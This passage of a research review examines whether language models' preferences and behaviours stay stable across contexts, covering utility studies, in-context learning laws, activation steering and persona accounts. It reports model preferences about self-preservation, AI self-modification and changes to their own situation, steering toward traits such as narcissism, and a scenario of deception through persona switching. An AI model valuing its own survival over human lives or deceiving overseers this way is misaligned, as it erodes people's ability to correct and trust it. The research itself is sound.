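Researchers had already seen context change the answers of much older models. In a small experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3 series, they put a short exchange before each test question, in which a user asked for a poem, story, satire or opinion piece and the assistant wrote one. In one example, the assistant accepted a plan to unplug it when the user asked directly, but rejected the plan after writing a poem in the first person. Across nine sets of questions, many of these exchanges barely changed the average answer, even where they changed the answers to individual questions.

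The stories made text-davinci-001 less likely to agree with statements of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but made a later model in the series, text-davinci-003, more likely to agree. The experiment used only four stories, so the exact sizes of the effects mean little. But a rule about stories based on the first model would have predicted the wrong direction for the second.

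### Twenty million questions about places

Trhlik and colleagues set out to retest two studies that had treated preferences as properties of a model. These were Mazeika and colleagues' work on utilities and *The silicon gaze*, an audit of ChatGPT by the geographers Kerche, Zook and Graham. Between March and May 2025, the geographers put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They instructed the model to pick one and answer with only its name.

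The audit covered 311 comparisons, such as which place has better bread or smarter people, and included 197 countries as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods. Kerche and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so a single comparison of countries took 38,612 questions (197 × 196). A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other country both times. If the two answers disagreed, neither score changed.

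ChatGPT tended to rank richer countries favourably. Asked where people are smarter, it put every high-income country in the top category and most African countries in the lowest. Kerche and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI and that developers cannot simply correct it. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), the model's answers reflect biases in the data behind it.

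The measurements were repeatable. The same question produced the same answer 97% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as the larger GPT-4o in 97% of cases on the one comparison Kerche and colleagues used to check. However, all of this evidence comes from prompts that forced the model to name a place. When they asked ChatGPT's ordinary web interface for the best country in the world, it wrote a long answer about different criteria instead of naming a country. They acknowledge that a forced choice suppresses ambiguity and nuance. The audit is therefore good evidence about what GPT-4o-mini does when it must name a place, but it doesn't show that the same ranking would appear in other contexts, such as a travel article.

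### Country rankings in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such rankings hold when the question is part of a task. They added a line before the question stating what the model is writing, and a line after the options instructing it to reason within that task. The model writes up to 768 tokens of reasoning and then chooses A or B. They used four tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script) and a neutral context with only the question. They found the same general patterns when they repeated the experiments without the reasoning.

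The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measurements. With 105 pairs of countries, two orders and 20 repetitions, each model made 126,000 choices. The experiment on utilities added 122,500 per model, for a total of more than 1.2 million across the five models.

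Trhlik and colleagues tested, for each model and trait, whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. Their test compares the two contexts on one pair of countries at a time and then pools the results. Of the 300 comparisons, 37% were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with the about 5% expected if context had no effect. The test may miss some changes, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the pooled result.

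Trhlik and colleagues then checked whether smaller changes would have the same effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing the question in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the sampling temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature rate is what chance alone would produce, and the paraphrase rate is less precise because it rests on only three significant results. They ran these controls only on this model, the open model most sensitive to context. Still, the gap is wide, and it supports their claim that tests with reworded questions give little information about the effects of changing the task.

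It is less clear that the model's preferences changed. A country's life expectancy is the same in a vlog as in a school essay, yet 31% of the comparisons on the two objective traits were significant, against 40% on the subjective ones. Context must therefore affect something other than preferences, such as how carefully the model recalls facts, and this could also explain some of the changes on subjective traits.

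Objective and subjective traits differ more clearly in the gap between the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South. In a ranking of 15, the difference in average rank between the two groups moved by only 0.4 places from context to context on objective traits, but by 1.9 places on subjective traits. All five models shifted towards the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North when answering a bare question. An audit that used only bare questions would therefore find more favouritism towards the North in these models than one that averaged across all five contexts.

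This counts against Kerche and colleagues' broader claim about generative AI, though it does not quite refute them, because GPT-4o-mini was not one of the five models. On subjective traits, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models favoured the Global South overall, so even the direction of the bias depends on the model.

### Utilities in five contexts

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues reduced Mazeika and colleagues' set of outcomes to 50, in six categories: human life, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems, and the model's own survival and values. They fitted the utilities in each context and set the utility of "no change" to zero in every one, so that the scores shared a reference point.

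The overall ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between two contexts, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.96. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues also divided one utility by the other to measure how much of one outcome the model would exchange for the other. For the median pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest.

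| Model | Significant differences in country choices | Outcomes that changed utility rank | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 70% | 3.68 |
| All five | 111 of 300 | 60.8% | 2.47 |

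The smallest model changed least and the most capable one changed most, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

A correlation of 0.96 is compatible with 60.8% of outcomes changing rank. Each outcome has ten chances to change, one for each pair of contexts, and with enough data even a small change can be statistically significant. The average change was 2.5 places out of 50. Easy cases also contribute a lot to the high correlation. Nuclear war should rank below a gift of $100 in any context, and a list with many such contrasts will produce a high correlation even if the model reorders everything in between.

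Within categories, the order was less stable. For outcomes about human life, the correlation between contexts averaged 0.88, and for the two contexts that disagreed most it averaged 0.71 across models. Trhlik and colleagues also count self-preservation among the unstable categories, but three of the five models put the outcomes in this category in exactly the same order in every context, and only their position relative to other outcomes changed. These shifts can still matter. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

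The data support an invariant theory of the broad order of preferences and a context-specific theory of the details. Defenders of invariant preferences are right that most of the ranking is the same across contexts, but most people could predict without an experiment that a model prefers a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a debt. The contested findings, such as whether a model values lives in one region above lives in another, concern the part of the ranking that depends on context.

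### Why the exchange rates look so unstable

The factor of 2.47 is harder to interpret than the changes in rank, because a small change in a denominator close to zero can change the ratio greatly. For example, if one outcome has a utility of 1.5 in two contexts and another's utility rises from 0.1 in the first to 0.3 in the second, the ratio falls from 15 to 5. An equal rise from 1.1 to 1.3 would lower the ratio only from 1.36 to 1.15.

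The choices depend on the difference between the utilities, not on their ratio. If every variance is 0.5, the model in the first example chooses the better outcome 92% of the time in one context and 88% in the other. An exchange rate can therefore fall by two thirds while the choices hardly change.

Using "no change" as the zero point for utilities causes a further problem, because a shift in the model's attitude to that one outcome alters every exchange rate. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1.5, a ratio of 2. If a new context makes "no change" more attractive by 0.5 relative to everything else, their utilities become 2.5 and 1, and the ratio rises to 2.5, even though the model's preference between the two outcomes is the same.

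Random error also makes the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, even if the true rate never changes, but it probably can't explain the typical result. The estimated rates would need errors of roughly 40% to produce a factor of 2.47 by chance. Each outcome took part in 980 choices per context, so the errors should be much smaller unless the utility is near zero. The extreme results are more doubtful. For Mistral Small 4, one pair of outcomes in twenty had exchange rates that differed by a factor of more than 155, most likely because of small denominators.

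Trhlik and colleagues also report a better measure, which divides by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million. That utility should be well above zero, yet the rate between money and a human life still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median. This makes it hard to report a single price that a model puts on a life. The factor of 1.89 can't be compared directly with the ten-to-one rate between American and Japanese lives that Mazeika and colleagues derived from fitted curves, but it is a good reason to ask whether that rate would be the same in a news article.

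These results all come from forced choices. In an exploratory experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 free texts each, on the same topics in the same five contexts, and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' order on each trait changed with the context, but the median difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points. Since these scores measure tone more than values, they neither confirm nor contradict the results on preferences. They show that a ranking can change a great deal when the differences between models are tiny.

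### Whose preferences appear in a vlog?

A speechwriter who works for two politicians will praise different policies on different days without changing her mind. Similarly, a model writing a vlog may name the country its narrator would find cooler, and a model writing a Reddit post may give the opinion of a typical Reddit user. If so, the experiment measured how well the models imitate other people.

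Trhlik and colleagues say they chose deployment contexts partly to avoid this, since a task, unlike a persona, doesn't change who the model should act as. This is plausible for a news article but much less so for the vlog, because by their own description the model has to speak as the user who will deliver the script.

If the first-person voice were the main cause of the changes, the vlog should stand apart from the other contexts. It does to some extent in the country rankings, given the common shift towards the Global South, but not in the utilities. The vlog and the school essay produced the most similar rankings, with significant differences for 12% of outcomes, while the Reddit post and the bare question produced the least similar, with significant differences for 34%. A Reddit post also has an implied author, so the objection may still hold there, but speaking as the user is not enough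 to explain the results.

The model might also be guessing what the user wants. Someone who asks for a Reddit post probably wants opinions that would do well on Reddit, and a helpful assistant would supply them. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about the user's expectations, but they say their claims about context-dependence apply regardless of the cause.

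This reply is enough for many purposes. An editor who uses a model to draft news articles needs to know which choices it makes in those articles, and results from bare questions could mislead her, whatever the reason for the difference. But the reply doesn't support the further suggestion that contexts activate distinct systems of judgement. A model with a single set of preferences that adjusts its answers to its audience could have produced the same data.

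The cause of the changes also matters for predicting behaviour in a new context. If they come from the model's guesses about the reader, describing a different reader should alter its choices even when the task stays the same, and telling it to ignore the reader's tastes should make its choices more similar across contexts. If the preferences themselves differ between contexts, both should have much less effect. Comparing the five contexts cannot separate these explanations, because naming a task sets the formality, audience and point of view all at once.

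### Who is asking

The AI developer Anthropic ran a test that changed much less than the whole task. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, includes a study of changes the model said it would like to its own situation, such as the ability to end conversations. Researchers asked whether the model would prefer such a change or a minor service to a user, such as saving someone several hours of work.

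They asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders of the options, and the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. They also varied who was asking and how. One version opened with a statement that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Another added a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training. The table shows the share of choices in favour of the change to the model's situation.

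| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training | Effect of the welfare team in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% | 0.2 |

One sentence of the system card swaps the 83% and the 91%, but the other models' figures and the main result stated just before support the order shown here.

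Rewording the question made little difference to Claude Mythos Preview, while adding one sentence about who was asking raised the rate by 24 percentage points. This strongly supports the distinction between changes of form and changes of context. The effect of the added sentence also differed between models, even on the log-odds scale and among models from one company. However, the order of the three models was the same in every version. Anthropic concludes that the rates reflect both the model and the context of the question.

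The objection about guessing is even stronger here. A model can guess from a welfare team's question which answer the team might hope to hear, and the note about training is almost an argument for that answer. The test also covers a narrow subject that few users will ever ask a model to make decisions about.

A second test in the same system card covered more ordinary preferences. Anthropic offered the model pairs from a set of 3,600 tasks, let it pick one from each pair, and rated the tasks from its choices. Researchers then changed the prompt, for example by asking for the most enjoyable or most engaging task, or by telling the model that other agents would complete whatever it left. The correlations between the resulting ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. When they asked which task was most helpful, the correlation with the original ratings was only 0.48. Someone can know which task would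 be most helpful and still prefer another, so that low figure isn't evidence of unstable preferences. The higher figures suggest that many task preferences survive moderate changes in the prompt, although these correlations are lower than the 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found for a much more varied list of outcomes.

### How many contexts are there?

A theory tied to a context needs a rule for deciding when two prompts belong to the same context. If every new wording created a new context, the theory would need separate constants for each prompt and could not generalise. The results for paraphrases suggest that we can usually treat reworded versions of a question as one context. But many changes to a prompt fall between a paraphrase and a new task. For example, nobody has tested whether one set of constants would cover both writing a news article for a tabloid and writing one for a financial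 newspaper.

Measuring every case is impractical. Repeating both experiments in one more context would take about 49,700 choices for each model, and would still cover only 15 countries, six traits and 50 outcomes. Trhlik and colleagues justify stopping at five contexts by arguing that these sit at different points on scales such as formality and audience, and that other writing tasks would probably fall near or between them.

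This is a prediction about contexts they did not measure, and an indexed theory gives no grounds for it. If the prediction is right, we should be able to tell roughly which preferences the model will express in a context from its position on those scales. Trhlik and colleagues also expect that broader coverage would reveal more instability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new contexts would fall between the old ones. Five contexts are too few to settle the matter, because a rule with a baseline and one coefficient each for formality, audience and point of view would use four constants for every outcome and could fit five measurements closely without being true.

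## The case for one law with context as a variable

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. Researchers have studied it more closely than most effects of context, so it is a natural place to look for a law with context as a variable. But in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial task and found that the models switched between four algorithms as context length and the amount of training changed. They concluded that universal claims about in-context learning "may be infeasible".

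### Four algorithms for one task

A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Park and colleagues drew between 4 and 2,048 random chains, usually with ten states each, and trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of 512 states. Each sequence came from one randomly chosen chain, and the data didn't label which one, so the transformer had to use the earlier part of a sequence to predict the rest.

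The four algorithms differ in two ways. An algorithm can count how often each state occurs (unigrams) or how often one state follows another (bigrams). It can then use the counts to recognise chains from training, which Park and colleagues call retrieval, or to estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone, which they call inference.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches state 90% of the time and the other 20%. The sequence so far is ABABABAB.

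| Algorithm | What it does with the sequence | Probability that A comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Counts four As and four Bs | 50% |
| Bigram inference | Counts three cases of B, all followed by A | 80% |
| Unigram retrieval | Averages the two chains, since both spend half their time in A | 55% |
| Bigram retrieval | Picks the first chain, since the second rarely switches seven times in a row | 90% |

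Bigram inference gives 80% instead of 100% because it starts with a count of one for every possible transition. If a training chain produced the sequence, bigram retrieval makes the best predictions. But if the sequence comes from a new chain that switches 60% of the time, bigram retrieval eventually settles on 90%, the switching rate of the closer training chain, while bigram inference approaches 60%.

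Park and colleagues shuffled the sequences to find out which algorithm a transformer was using. Shuffling changes the order of the states but not their frequencies, so it should affect only the bigram algorithms. They also checked whether predictions for new chains were closer to the training chains than to a new set of random chains, as would be the case if the transformer were using retrieval.

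The transformer relied on retrieval when there were few training chains and on inference when there were many. The change could be abrupt. After 839 training steps, predictions for new chains improved sharply once there were about 64 training chains. With intermediate numbers of chains, the transformer started with retrieval, switched to inference and then slowly returned to retrieval. Its predictions for new chains improved and then worsened, even though its loss on the training chains changed smoothly.

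The boundaries also depended on the design of the experiment. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared, and bigram inference almost never appeared when the chains had two states instead of ten. A researcher who had studied only one of these networks would often have been wrong about the others.

Even so, Park and colleagues could describe the switching with a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, which matched the transformer's predictions almost perfectly. They estimated the weights using only sequences from training chains, and the same weights then predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. But they had to estimate new weights for each stage of training and each number of chains, so their theory is still tied to a context.

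### A rule for the switching

A system that switches between behaviours can still follow a single law. Water can be ice, liquid or steam, and one diagram of temperature and pressure shows which to expect. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to find the equivalent for transformers. Three of the four people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one.

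They reduced the list of strategies to two. A memorising strategy assumes that every new sequence comes from one of the tasks in training. A generalising strategy assumes that it could come from any task of the same general kind. Wurgaft and colleagues compared small transformers with these strategies in three settings:

- predicting which type of ball will come out of an urn next, given the balls drawn so far;
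- predicting the output of a noisy linear function, given pairs of inputs and outputs;
- labelling an item, given a sequence of labelled items that includes a noisy version of it.

Suppose the training data contained only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new sequence has six red balls and four blue ones. This sequence is 16 times as likely to come from the first urn as from the second, so the memorising strategy gives a 76% chance that the next ball is red. The generalising strategy, which treats every proportion of red balls as equally likely beforehand, gives 58%.

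The proposed law calculates how much weight the transformer gives to each strategy. It uses Bayes' rule, which combines the initial plausibility of a hypothesis with how well it predicts the data:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

Here η is the log-odds of the memorising strategy against the generalising one, N is the number of training steps and D is the number of training tasks. ΔL is how much lower the loss on the training data is for memorising than for generalising. The last term measures how much more complex the memorising strategy is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code for each strategy together with the data it needs. Since memorising requires a record of every training task, its complexity grows with D. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformer's predictions.

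The sigmoid function, σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), converts the log-odds η into a weight between 0 and 1. The predicted behaviour is σ(η) times the memorising prediction plus (1 − σ(η)) times the generalising prediction. In the urn example, the transformer should give red a probability of 67% if η is 0, and 74% if η is 2.

The trade-off between loss and complexity explains why a transformer can learn to generalise and later stop. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler, generalising strategy. As training continues, the savings in loss from memorising add up until they outweigh its complexity, and the model switches to memorising. More tasks delay the switch because they make memorising more complex.

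Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants on some combinations of N and D, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and found that the formula also predicted behaviour on the other combinations. They repeated this with networks of different widths, contexts of different lengths and tasks of different sizes. On average, and without access to the network's weights, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression setting, agreed with the transformer's labels 92% of the time, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformer's predictions about urns.

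The formula also makes predictions that nobody built into it. If α were 0.5, for instance, doubling the complexity term relative to the loss term would quadruple the training time needed before memorising takes over. Wurgaft and colleagues found that this time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two crossings they observed came later than the formula predicted.

These results answer Park and colleagues in nearly the same setting that they studied. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their account could be extended to all four algorithms, but they tested only two, and only on sequences from training tasks. Part of the pattern may hold well beyond transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same progression from generalising to memorising in kernel regression, a much simpler method that makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity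 between examples.

The formula is hard to apply to a real language model. Wurgaft and colleagues needed a full list of the training tasks and the distribution those tasks came from, though not the model's weights. They had both because they created the data. Nobody can write down the memorising strategy for a model trained on a large part of the internet, let alone compress it to measure its complexity.

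### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar idea to language models that people actually use. They asked each model whether a given statement was something it would say, and allowed only "Yes" or "No". Before the question, they placed up to 128 examples in which the assistant answered like someone with a certain trait. The main traits were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, which models rarely express by default.

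They also steered the models, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To build the vector, they took the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of answers. They then multiplied it by a number m and added it at a single layer. Their equation combines both influences:

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the model acts on concept c, such as narcissism, given the prompt x. N is now the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. The constant a converts steering strength into log-odds, while γ and α determine how quickly the examples add up. (An intermediate formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which under the usual definition of the sigmoid would make the probability fall as examples accumulate. The final equation has the right sign.)

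Examples and steering enter the equation for different reasons. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing evidence are the prior log-odds plus the strength of the evidence. Examples of narcissistic answers are evidence for narcissism, so their contribution grows with their number, N. The steering term is based on the assumption that a model represents the concept as a direction in its activations, so that moving along it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as a change in the model's prior.

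In a simplified version, suppose the prior log-odds of a narcissistic answer are −6, a probability of 0.25%, and each example adds 0.5. After 12 examples, the log-odds reach 0 and the probability reaches 50%. If steering adds 2, the log-odds start at −4 and reach 0 after 8 examples.

The paper's own equation differs from this by raising N to the power 1−α, so each example adds less than the one before. The last two columns of the table show an invented case with α = 0.5. I chose γ so that the unsteered model still crosses 50% at 12 examples.

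| Examples | Equal evidence, no steering | Equal evidence, steering +2 | Diminishing evidence, no steering | Diminishing evidence, steering +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 7% | 37% |
| 8 | 12% | 50% | 25% | 71% |
| 12 | 50% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 | 88% | 98% | 72% | 95% |

With diminishing evidence, the same steering moves the crossing from 12 examples to about 5, because the last few examples contributed little. Steering by −2 would delay the crossing to about 21 examples, compared with 16 in the simplified version. In both versions, steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row. As with the invented refusal rates, the effect looks much less regular in percentage points. It is less than 2 points with no examples, but reaches 46 points with 8 examples when evidence diminishes.

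### How well the equation predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues measured behaviour with 25 different numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, and averaged over 100 random sets of examples. They fitted the four constants with a few neighbouring steering strengths left out, then predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities, averaged across the five traits, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The equation also predicted where the probability would cross 50%, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

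It also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model adopted a trait after only a few examples. On a more ordinary task, in which a model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, the correlation was 0.96. It fell to 0.87 for traits that models express more readily, such as an interest in science.

These correlations make the equation look somewhat better than it is. Models adopt most of the traits quickly, so many of the observed probabilities are close to 100%, and any curve that rises and levels off will match those. As with the utilities, a high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right. The crossing points are a harder test, and the equation did well on them.

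The additive effect is the most important result for the wider question. Cartwright used the example of potatoes cooked in salted water at high altitude to argue that knowing what two causes do separately does not tell us what they do together. Here, though, examples and steering are very different kinds of cause, and adding their effects in log-odds roughly predicts the results of combinations not used in the fitting.

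Bigelow and colleagues also found where the equation stops working. The effect of steering was regular for m between about −3 and 3 for the first three traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two kinds of nihilism. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The equation fits averages better than it fits individual prompts. A developer could use it to estimate the average number of harmful examples needed to override a model's training, but a particular set might do so with far fewer.

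### How much indexing comes back

The equation needs four constants for each combination of trait and model, far fewer than the 725 average probabilities they describe. But the main experiments covered five traits in three models, which makes 60 constants, and the equation provides no way to calculate them for a sixth trait or a fourth model.

The held-out test doesn't fill this gap. It checks predictions about the effect of new steering strengths on a trait whose constants researchers have already estimated from the same kinds of prompt. Steering also acts on the activations, so changing its strength doesn't change the context.

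Defenders of the law can reply that physics works similarly. A stiff spring and a soft one follow the same law of extension with different constants, and engineers measure the constant for each spring. One of the four constants here is just as easy to measure, because b is the log-odds of the behaviour with no examples and no steering. The comparison is fair as long as the constants don't change between measurement and use. A spring keeps its constant when it is moved to another room, but it is not yet known whether constants fitted under one system prompt would hold under another.

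Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to derive one of the constants from a measurable feature. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced random walks on a hidden network, either a grid with 24 links or a ring with 16, and measured how often it predicted a word that could come next. They proposed that the model's prior log-odds for a structure fall with the length of its description:

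b = b₀ − λ × (length in bits)

The grid takes 96 bits to describe and the ring 64. The fitted λ was positive, so the model needed more evidence for the more complex structure. This is the right kind of rule because it would predict the prior for a third structure before anyone tested it. However, with two structures and two constants, b₀ and λ, the rule can match any pair of priors exactly, so the data could only test the sign of λ. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that a version with separate learning rates for the grid and the ring did much better than one with shared rates, so the learning rates also depended on the structure.

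The law also needs a list of the concepts or strategies that compete. Bigelow and colleagues compare one trait with its absence, and Park and colleagues could work out four algorithms because they had designed the task. Outside such experiments, the list is harder to draw up and may differ between models. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest favoured the combined answer.

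If researchers leave an important strategy off the list, the law will fail in ways that changing its constants can't fix. If they can add strategies whenever a prediction fails, no result can show that the law is wrong. The list therefore has to be fixed in advance, just like the inputs.

Results on ordinary tasks also raise doubts about a smooth change from one strategy to another. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) swapped the labels in eight standard sentiment and topic datasets, so that "positive" meant negative, and tested whether models followed the examples in the prompt or the labels' usual meaning. The models frequently switched back and forth between the two. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, η only rises during training, so for a fixed set of tasks it can cross zero only once. To account for repeated switching, the formula would need another term or would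 have to be replaced.

### When the same evidence has different weights

A law in which N is the number of examples assumes that examples of the same kind count equally, apart from diminishing returns. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with coin tosses, where the correct weight of the evidence is known exactly. If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), whether they saw a list of the tosses or only the counts.

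Li and colleagues gave models 64 tosses in one of these two forms, followed by 16 new tosses, and measured how far the models' estimates moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For example, an ideal observer who has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and then sees 12 heads in 16 should move from an estimate of 50% to 55%. The estimate would jump to 65% if the old evidence were worth only 9 tosses, and would reach only 52% if it were worth 151.

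Those two figures are the extremes that Li and colleagues found for summaries. Across nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a list and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The result also depended on the question. For Qwen3.5-397B, the same summary was worth 9 tosses when the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and 25 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

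Even the layout could determine whether new tosses affected the prediction. When they continued the line of the old record instead of starting a separate, labelled line, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss did not respond to them at all. Paraphrasing had only a small effect on the country rankings described earlier, but evidently not every kind of judgement is that robust.

Li and colleagues also found a limit to the idea that steering changes a model's prior. Bigelow and colleagues kept their steering on while the model read the examples, whereas Li and colleagues changed the activations once, at the end of a record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses then removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Qwen3.8-27B retained the change about as well as a belief based on real tosses. The equation therefore covers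 steering that stays on, but a one-off change needs a separate account that may vary by model.

The results were much more orderly when models reasoned before answering. Three of the open-weight models then wrote out the counts and added the new tosses to them, and they gave the 64 tosses a weight of between 58 and 67 whether these appeared as a summary or a list. Two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight close to 64, although GPT-6 Sol gave summaries less weight than lists. This is encouraging for a universal law, since the constants approach a value that can be calculated in advance. However, reasoning may not bring preferences into line in the same way, because a model can calculate the correct answer about a coin toss but not which country has the better vibes.

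Free text is even harder to model. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that models' beliefs change smoothly as they read a story, and that a few dimensions are enough to describe the changes. But it notes that the process is difficult to model directly because the rate at which evidence accumulates "varies enormously" with the text. In the belief-dynamics equation, this would mean a different γ for each story.

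The same problem arises with deployment contexts. The equation uses the number of examples, so it can't account for a line telling the model that it is writing a vlog until someone measures how far that line shifts the log-odds of each choice. Measuring every line separately would produce an indexed theory. But if the effects of different features add, researchers can measure far fewer cases. With five tasks and five audiences, measuring a choice in nine well-chosen combinations would be enough to predict it in the other 16. The steering experiments make this worth trying, and measuring those 16 would test the predictions.

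## The case for explaining behaviour by persona

People can write an unlimited number of prompts, but many prompts may affect a model in the same way, by changing which persona it expresses. If so, researchers could tie a theory to personas instead of contexts. They would still have to find out which persona each context brings out and how that persona behaves, but all the contexts that bring out the same persona would share one set of constants.

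In the strictest version of this view, once we know the persona, the rest of the context doesn't help predict how the model will answer a question. A model would make different choices in a news article and a vlog only if its persona differed between them. In a weaker version, the situation can matter too, as long as each persona reacts in the same way to the same kind of situation. For example, a shy man may consistently talk freely to his sister and hardly at all to his boss for years.

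### An author and its characters

Marks and colleagues defend a version of this view that they call the persona selection model. They compare the language model to an author with a large cast of characters, one of which is the Assistant, and argue that this character's traits explain much of an AI assistant's behaviour.

The account also predicts how training generalises. Marks and colleagues expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38. Bird names have no logical connection to the number of states, but someone who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century.

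Some of the evidence for explaining behaviour by persona comes from slips. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded any of this. The slips are good evidence that assistants draw on characters from human writing, but weaker evidence that one character with stable traits governs most of their behaviour.

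Models also make mistakes that few people would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that the sum was right, answered that it was wrong, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the model portraying its character poorly, as when a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water gives a character the wrong figure. This is plausible, but if humanlike behaviour supports the persona account and other behaviour counts as poor portrayal, few observations can contradict the account.

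A harder case is text that the Assistant isn't supposed to write, such as the user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to flip a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message by stating how the coin landed. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. When the researchers varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it still favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

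The Assistant's traits may have leaked into the user's words, or the model may have acquired preferences that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues consider both possibilities and think the evidence doesn't settle how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain.

They also describe how a model could mislead people without any dishonest character. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know. A complete description of both characters would miss the deception, which comes from the rule for switching between them.

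### Measuring the distance from the Assistant

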